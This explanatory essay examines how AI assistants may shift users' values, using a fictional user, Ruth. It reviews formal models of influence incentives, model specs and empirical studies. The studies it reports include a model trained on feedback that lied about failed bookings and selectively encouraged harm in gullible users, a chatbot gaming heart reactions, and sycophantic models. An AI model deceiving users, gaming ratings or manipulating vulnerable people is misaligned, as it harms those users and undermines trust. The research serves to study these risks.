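Hanson thinks that competition and chance have shaped values more than careful reflection has, and that they would continue to without AI, so he sees no reason for people who worry about drift to focus on AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) reads Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as arguing that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in other conditions. If that is right, it should also worry anyone who cares what our own descendants will want, since they will live in conditions nobody has seen.

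Hanson isn't saying that drift is harmless. His challenge is that anyone who is especially alarmed by drift through AI needs a special reason.

A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* accepts that value drift isn't specific to AI, but thinks AI makes it urgent because everything will change much faster. Hanson grants that speed matters to some people, mostly those who care about more than the next few years but less about distant centuries than near ones. People who care only about the next few years should expect little drift at either speed, and people who care equally about every future century should expect an enormous amount eventually, however fast it happens.

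How fast values change also affects whether people can correct a mistake. Suppose a bad change of values takes ten years to do visible harm. If values turn over every thirty years, many people will still hold the old standard when the harm appears and will recognise it, but if they turn over every five, people will have changed standards twice by then. Fast change is dangerous when it outpaces public argument, but it isn't always bad. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from about a quarter of adults in the mid-1990s to about 70 per cent by the early 2020s, after a great deal of such argument.

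Another possible reason is that a few AI systems may shape everyone's values. Imagine that friends, books and accidents push the values of each of a million people by one unit in a random direction. The pushes mostly cancel out, and the average moves by about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001 units. If one assistant pushed everyone by just 0.05 units in the same direction, the average would move fifty times as far. Fewer people would also be able to tell Ruth that she had changed. But schools, churches and television have pushed whole populations before, and assistants that adapt to each user may push them in different directions. The strength of this reason depends on how uniform the push is, which researchers would have to measure.

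The best reason is that the influencer may have its own interests. This isn't new either, since employers gain when their staff care about success for its own sake, and rulers gain from patriotism. But Ruth's assistant is her secretary, adviser and confidant at once, and the company behind it earns more if she wants what the company can supply. If that interest shapes the assistant's behaviour, its influence stops depending on the reasons, as with the adviser who mentions only half of them. An AI system with its own aims would pose the same problem, whatever the company's interests.

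So Hanson is right that AI isn't special merely because it changes people. A human adviser in the assistant's position would have the same conflict of interest and be just as worrying, which is why the law gives trustees and lawyers duties to the people they serve. Speed and scale make the conflict of interest worse, but they would be much less worrying without it.

### What developers' rules say about influence

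AI companies have written duties of this kind for their own models. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the default rules in OpenAI's first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would have forbidden the argument about meat. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later version that told models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to help them make their own best decisions. This is better because it restricts steering with an agenda but still allows persuasion.

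In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

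*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that come close to the test of informed reflection. OpenAI wants its models to consider how users might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can point this out. But it shouldn't treat a prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This is a sensible addition because it leaves the reflecting to the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

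*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which contains Anthropic's rules for its Claude models as of May 2026, allows people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Claude may influence beliefs and actions by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation.

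Askell and Carlsmith also address two of the reasons for special alarm. Claude talks to so many people that promoting its own views could make everyone think alike, so they want it to be wary of doing that. They don't want it to favour Anthropic's interests when it decides how to help users, and they want people to return to it only because it does them good, as they would to a trusted friend. They admit that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they intend. Experiments are needed to find out whether users' judgements stay independent.

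These rules are best suited to influence within a conversation, where a model can notice that it is flattering someone or leaving out an awkward fact. Ruth's drift included no such moment. The assistant wasn't trying to influence her, so a rule about its attempts to do so would not have caught the drift. She had asked for every letter it drafted, and she would probably have endorsed each one on reflection.

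The assistant's memory might help Ruth more. OpenAI's new guidance covers how models should use past conversations to understand what people want, and Newsroom America mentions memories as part of that evidence. Her assistant still has what she told it in the first week. Once a year, it could remind her that she had meant to finish a book and see more of her brother, ask whether she still wanted to, and accept her answer. She might say no, but that would be her first actual decision about these goals in ten years.

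## Which values a system should serve when it changes them

If Ruth tells her assistant that she no longer wants to write the book, somebody still has to decide whether it should serve what she wanted at thirty-four or what she wants now, at forty-four. If its training counts her present approval as success, the assistant can succeed by changing what she wants. Carroll and colleagues, who told the story of Alice and the fast food, built a mathematical model of this problem and compared eight answers to it, all of which have serious flaws.

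### A standard that can move

The model extends a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a task in which each choice affects the next. The process consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the system's horizon. For Ruth's assistant, the state might include her calendar and unanswered letters, an action might be drafting a reply, and the reward would be how much she values the result.

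In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward rule never changes. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has a reward rule for each value of θ and lets θ change. In the paperclip game, θ was a fixed fact about what the human wanted. Here it covers everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and moods, because engineers' methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate these from preferences. Each action changes the probabilities of both the next state of the world and the next θ.

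To find out whether a system has influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have developed otherwise. The model compares the system's policy with a policy of inaction, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if:

P(path of θ over time, given the policy) ≠ P(path of θ over time, given inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy influences the person in this sense. The influence need not be harmful or intended. A tutor who teaches a child to enjoy algebra influences her, and so does a system that changes someone's tastes as a side effect.

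Often it makes no difference which θ the system serves. For example, Ruth wants train tickets for the right day both at thirty-four and at forty-four. A task is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob value the system's actions as follows:

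| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops being one. No policy is best for both, so the task is normatively ambiguous.

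Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because natural Bob judges it, and each later one scores 100 because converted Bob does. Over *n* steps, doing nothing scores 10*n*, and showing him conspiracy theories every time scores 100(*n* − 1) − 100.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
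| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence becomes worthwhile from the third step, even though nobody told the system to change what Bob believes.

Defending the result on the ground that the converted Bob is more satisfied assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, and it is doubtful that anyone could measure that. Natural Bob might try to protect himself by scoring his conversion far lower, to reflect all the future steps he would hate. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and this could go on forever.

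Maximising satisfaction as people feel it can even go against what every version of a person wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. Both versions prefer inaction, but the system influences the person at every step except the last, because influencing someone who has already been influenced yields 20, while leaving an uninfluenced person alone yields only 5.

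Siding with the person as they were can seem wrong in other cases. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, yet the two cases are mathematically identical. No formula that uses only the scores and how θ changes can treat them differently. To distinguish them, it would need more information, such as whether the influence depended on good reasons.

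### Derek and the poetry

Serving people's original values may not safely remove a system's incentive to change them, even though the changed person's approval would no longer count in the system's favor. Carroll and colleagues show why with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it did, he would dislike living as a poet.

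A system that serves Derek's original values will get him writing and keep him writing, because he originally values being a poet. But living that life changes his values, and by his new ones he scores every step of it at −10. Serving his original values therefore leaves him worse off by the values he ends up with.

Some people would defend the assistant, since we often admire people who pursue a vocation that makes them miserable. It would be easier to defend if it encouraged Derek for a year and stopped when he asked. But it has no reason to stop when he asks, because it serves a different version of him.

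### Eight objectives

The table shows the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. R(θ, t) is the value the person would put on what happens at step *t* if their state of mind were θ. Their actual state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₙ at the end. The last two columns show what the best policy does if Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts wanting to be a poet.

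| Objective | What the system does | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximises Σ R(θₜ, t) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Maximises Σ R(θₙ, t) | Converts him | Encourages poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | Maximises Σ R(θ₀, t) | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Maximises Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(θ, t) | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
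| Constrained real-time reward | Maximises Σ R(θₜ, t), but only with policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Maximises R(θₜ, t) at each step, ignoring later steps | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry |
| Privileged reward | Maximises Σ R(θ\*, t), where someone has chosen θ\* as the right standard | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* |
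| ParetoUD | Chooses a policy that no reachable θ ranks below inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the system even more reason to influence people than real-time reward does, because the opinions they held along the way don't count. The system does well to convert Bob in a single step, because the converted Bob looks back on his conversion and rates it 100. Training on people's ratings, such as Ruth's yearly ones, can resemble this objective, because people rate an answer only after it has affected them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn from individuals, but also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's wishes.

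Besides the problem in Derek's case, initial reward can cause lock-in. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Asking him from time to time what he wants may not help, because he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even though Charlie would have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises personalised assistants for aiming at the preferences they currently infer and not allowing for change in the user or in society.

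Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the values people would have developed without the system. This lets Charlie outgrow his old habits, provided he would have done so anyway. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system still pushes him into poetry. It also doesn't reward the system for helping people develop better values than they would have reached alone, which is much of what we want from a good teacher.

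Myopic reward removes any benefit from changing people now to please them later. But a system that considers only the present step will still show Bob conspiracy theories if he already believes them, because showing them scores 100 and stopping scores −100.

Privileged reward works well if somebody chooses the right θ\*, but the objective was meant to solve the problem of choosing it. Yudkowsky's proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer is an example. Even a well-chosen θ\* can lead a system to change people so that they no longer hold it, as Derek's ambition does.

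The other two objectives avoid these failures by being very cautious. Under constrained real-time reward, the system may not alter how θ develops at all, so it can't nudge Diana, and in most of the paper's examples the best it can do is nothing. ParetoUD, which stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability, allows influence if every version of the person would accept the whole policy. If EU(θ, π) is the total value that someone in state θ expects from policy π, the condition is:

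EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ

This rule works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob and Diana, one version of the person always objects, so the system must do nothing. An assistant following this rule might also have had to avoid the argument about meat, because the younger Ruth would probably have disliked where it led.

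The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. A company could reasonably use real-time reward for booking trains and a much more cautious objective for political news. Carroll and colleagues remain fairly hopeful, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of how to do it. They also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent an objective once someone has chosen it. Someone still has to make that choice on moral grounds.

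### How far ahead the system plans

Converting Bob increases the system's total reward only if the system plans at least three steps ahead, which suggests limiting how far ahead systems plan. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to support this. It covers simplified cases with a finite number of states, no randomness and two possible values of θ, where a change from the first to the second is permanent. Suppose some policy gives the changed person a higher average real-time reward per step than any policy could give without the change. Then, if the planning horizon is long enough, every best policy under real-time reward changes the person.

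The proof relies on the change taking a fixed number of steps. However much reward the system loses during those steps, the loss averaged over the whole horizon shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, while the average gain per step afterwards stays the same. Suppose an assistant can earn 10 points per step from Ruth as she is, or 10.1 if it changes her, and it loses 1,000 points making the change. Changing her becomes worthwhile after 10,000 steps, which is less than three years at ten requests a day.

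The theorem implies that a small gain in satisfaction can justify a large change in a person if the relationship lasts long enough, and companies want their relationships with customers to last. Real assistants won't necessarily make such changes, because the theorem concerns the best policy, which training may never find. It also doesn't specify how long the relationship must last.

Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem, because some influence works immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses readers' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead publishes it, while one that looks further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough to reward making users addicted. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence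 is the best policy only for horizons of six to fifteen steps.

It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose the company trains Ruth's assistant to choose each reply by predicting whether she will renew her subscription. The assistant looks short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time, but its prediction covers everything that happens before renewal. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys and retrains such a system, and the system's predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole period.

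### What Ruth would have wanted without the assistant

Three of the eight objectives, and the definition of influence, depend on what would happen if the system did nothing. That is easy to work out for Bob, who returns to his natural state as soon as the system leaves him alone, but Ruth has no such state to return to after ten years with an assistant.

If we imagine that her assistant stops working tomorrow, we start from the values she has now, so we count the assistant's influence over the past ten years as part of her natural development. Imagining that she never had an assistant is better, but there is no record of that life. A colleague without an assistant is an imperfect guide to it, because he works and corresponds with people who have them. We could also compare her assistant with a human secretary, who might have influenced her too.

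Researchers who study social media face the same difficulty. To measure how much a feed amplifies certain material, they have compared it with posts in date order, another recommendation system, a random selection or no platform at all. A feed that looks influential by one comparison could look harmless by another. Kanwal and Tran's influence budget also depends on the comparison chosen.

A randomised trial would help measure the average effect. Suppose researchers gave assistants to half of a large group of volunteers and found ten years later that 30 per cent of that half had abandoned a long personal project, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. If the assistants kept nobody from giving up, about a third of the users who gave up did so because of the assistants. Ruth couldn't learn from the trial whether she was one of them, but the company would learn that its product had this effect,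 which may be enough to justify changing it.

The inaction test also gets easier to pass as people become more dependent. Suppose Ruth can manage well alone in the first year, so that inaction is worth 50 by both her old and her new values. An assistant that draws her away from the book is worth 40 by her old values and 90 by her new ones, so ParetoUD rules it out. Ten years later, she is out of practice at writing letters and managing her money, and inaction is worth only 20 by either standard. The same assistant now passes the test. A company could therefore satisfy the rule by first making its product hard to do without.

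Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define, but think the concept is still useful for analysing systems in theory. They say developers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. This is sensible advice, and it applies most strongly to assistants that people use every day for years.

### Training on users' approval

The model shows when influence would benefit a system, but a real system still has to discover this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. They trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated behaviour more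 likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. The rounds continued until approval stopped rising.

The experiment used about 128,000 starting conversations, in which users discussed personal problems as if in therapy, asked for help with bookings, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. Within a few rounds, the model learned to tell them it had made the booking. It also learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or violence, and to agree with extreme political views.

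At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This makes the problem hard to find, because an inspector who checked the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible ones.

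Obvious defences worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but made little difference to its harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The manipulative models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little or not at all. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

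These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model was tiny by today's standards, and the researchers designed some of the users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. It also tested influence over ratings within a conversation or two-step exchange, not changes in values over ten years. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, so they did not confirm the danger of long horizons. The finding about the 2 per cent still matters because it follows from the objective. A system that maximises approval does best by treating people differently if they reward different things.

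Companies have since trained models on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that people leave on about one message in a thousand. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts each.

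| | No weight on Love reactions | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart (a Love reaction) at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Saying goodbye to get hearts is a crude trick, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's values changed. But Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a system that shaped what people wanted could do the most harm.

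*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chatbots for social use, reports similar problems. Models that predicted thumbs-up ratings gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions. They also gave higher scores to flattery, because people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. The developers stopped using these predictions as a direct training target and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. This reduces the pressure to please but does not remove it, since a pleasing answer is still more likely to be chosen.

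Another approach is to look for influence after a system is released. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was to people's beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

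In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training. Although trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model sometimes scored riskier answers higher and didn't reliably discourage them. These results fit the worry about real-time reward, although people may also approve because they sincerely want someone else to decide.

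A warning during the conversation might help people judge for themselves. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that tells users about manipulative tactics, and uses shifts in belief to test whether the interface reduces the tactics' effect. The paper defines manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. An interface like this might catch an assistant that was secretly selling something, but not a drift like Ruth's.

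Sharma and colleagues found about fifty cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements, but their method could detect one only if the person recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Ruth has never regretted a letter to her brother, so she wouldn't have appeared in their results.

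## How people's judgments shift when they use AI

Experiments can get closer to detecting a drift like Ruth's than searching through single conversations can. Researchers give some people an AI system, give others a different one or none, and compare what the two groups think afterwards. These experiments leave little doubt that AI systems can change what people think, but it is much less clear whether AI systems change what people value.

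Most of the experiments did not measure value drift, which would require a lasting change in what a person cares about for its own sake. If Ruth changes her mind about whether prisoners should vote, she may still have the same values. Her judgment about whether a face looks sad is even less closely related to her values, and what she does may reflect her values or only her habits.

### A small bias that grows

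In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 participants groups of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified groups as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

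The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. A program that could learn nothing from the faces, only that 53 per cent of the answers were "more sad", would match 53 per cent of people's answers by always answering "more sad", but only 50 per cent by giving each answer half the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained their program on random answers in this proportion, it did answer "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers in the same proportion, the bias didn't grow.

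Another 50 people then did the task with the biased program. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. Beforehand, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the program, they gave "more sad" as their first answer 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and 61.4 per cent by the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answers for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it.

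People who instead saw other people's answers developed no such bias. This was partly because those answers were less biased than the program's, and partly because people defer more to AI. They changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the program and 11 per cent of those with a person. When the researchers told people that human answers came from an AI, some bias appeared.

Accurate AI can also improve people's judgments. In a task about moving dots, people became more accurate when they worked with an accurate program, and more biased by about the same amount when they worked with a biased one. But they thought the accurate program had influenced them more.

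In a further experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 100 people to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes. Some then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. They went from choosing white men 32 per cent of the time to 38 per cent. The rate stayed about the same among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

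None of these tasks measured values, and Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether the biases lasted. People also have little reason to stand by a half-second impression of twelve faces, so they may change it more easily than a judgment about something they care about.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion.

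A larger, later study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), describes two experiments with 2,582 people, using an assistant that suggested biased endings to their sentences. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and whether felons should vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In a survey after the task, people's opinions had moved towards the views in its suggestions. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text.

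Most participants didn't notice the bias, and telling them about it before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift in their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This suggests that warning labels may not protect people.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on logs of 1,291 writing sessions, offers an explanation. People who write alone search their memory for ideas. When a suggestion appears at the cursor, they evaluate it and build on it instead. Someone writing about the death penalty might have thought first of wrongful convictions, but the assistant has already mentioned deterrence, so she writes about that.

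This kind of influence fails the test for legitimate change because it doesn't depend on the reasons for or against a view. The assistant would have promoted the opposite view just as strongly if the researchers had set it up to. But both studies measured opinions straight after the task, and an opinion formed in ten minutes may not last.

### Flattery after a quarrel

In personal matters, an AI system can influence someone simply by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading AI models of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer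 in 51 per cent of cases on average. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer comparison. Across a range of questions, the models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did.

To find out how this affects users, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight rounds. The system was flattering in half the conditions and readier to disagree in the other half. In another experiment, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and one AI response to it, then answered questions as if they were that person. The table shows how much flattery changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

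| | Someone else's conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effect was much smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the conflict than the AI did. Even so, one conversation made them about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or put things right. The flattering system was less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things, which may explain part of the effect.

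People rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the system more and were more eager to use it again. The developers of social chatbots also found that flattery raises ratings like these.

These experiments measured how people judged their own conduct and what they intended to do, but not whether they later apologised. Both groups in each experiment used AI, so the results don't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than a loyal friend, who might also take their side. Someone can also wrongly blame her brother for a quarrel without caring about him any less, though doing this after every quarrel for ten years may end the relationship.

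### What happens in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied how often something similar happens outside the laboratory, using Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software. When beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was flattery. The model often confirmed what the user already suspected, such as what a partner was secretly thinking, but it rarely made things up.

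Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about one in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, since the method detects only what users mention in the same conversation.

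Users rated risky conversations favorably, including some that had done harm. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs scored above average, while those in which they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it scored well below. A company can therefore use ratings to detect only the harm that users notice, and people who have just adopted a false belief usually think they have learned something.

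Between late 2024 and late 2025, risky conversations became more common among those that users rated. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because the models changed, because more vulnerable people began leaving ratings, or because people became more willing to confide in an AI. Their study has no comparison group and looks at each conversation separately, so it can show that beliefs and actions sometimes go wrong in conversations with AI, but not how much the AI contributed. It also didn't measure anyone's values before and after they used AI.

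### Moral judgments

The experiment that comes closest to measuring values is small. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who has performed poorly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above five, and for strictness if they had rated it below five.

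When the chatbot argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed. The further changes over those two weeks were too small to distinguish from chance, although the abstract describes the effect as growing.

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is a problem with the design because people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time, with or without a conversation. The control cases averaged about 5.4, so any such movement in them would mostly have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but comparing cases that started from equally extreme ratings would have been more convincing.

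If the effect is real, it is worrying, because the same chatbot made the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending only on their initial judgments. People also found it no more or less convincing than the neutral chatbot. But people's judgments about a case can change without their values changing. Someone may become more lenient about the manager because she has thought of a good reason for the promotion, while caring about fairness as much as ever. Judgments about how severely to punish people showed no consistent change, which also suggests that the conversations hadn't changed people's underlying values.

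*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom followed the advice when it was badly justified.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The largest long experiment of 2026 found very little effect on people's political views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features and gave American voters a month to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of these participants had a single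 conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If people had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the quiet persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

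One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the argument. But rarity isn't the full explanation, because the effect on people who did encounter it was still only about 0.07, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else evidently persuades people much less than a sustained argument.

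Quiet persuasion also had a downside for the company, because people in that group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. These results are good evidence against the fear that a company could covertly change a population's politics with a few lines of instructions, and a reason not to assume that laboratory effects carry over to daily life.

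It is weaker evidence about Ruth. She asks her assistant to write to her brother every week, so it has regular chances to influence how she deals with him. Nobody designed it to change her mind, so there is no hidden argument for her to notice. She is more like people who write with autocomplete, whose opinions shifted in one session by about as many points as those of people who had the open conversation.

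A side experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that such shifts can last for weeks. People discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or even-handedly. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60 per cent of that shift remained three weeks later.

AI's power to persuade can also do good. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If the chatbots used accurate evidence, people were responding to good reasons, and the change wasn't drift. But chatbots can also persuade people of false claims, so the trials are reassuring only about chatbots whose makers want them to tell the truth.

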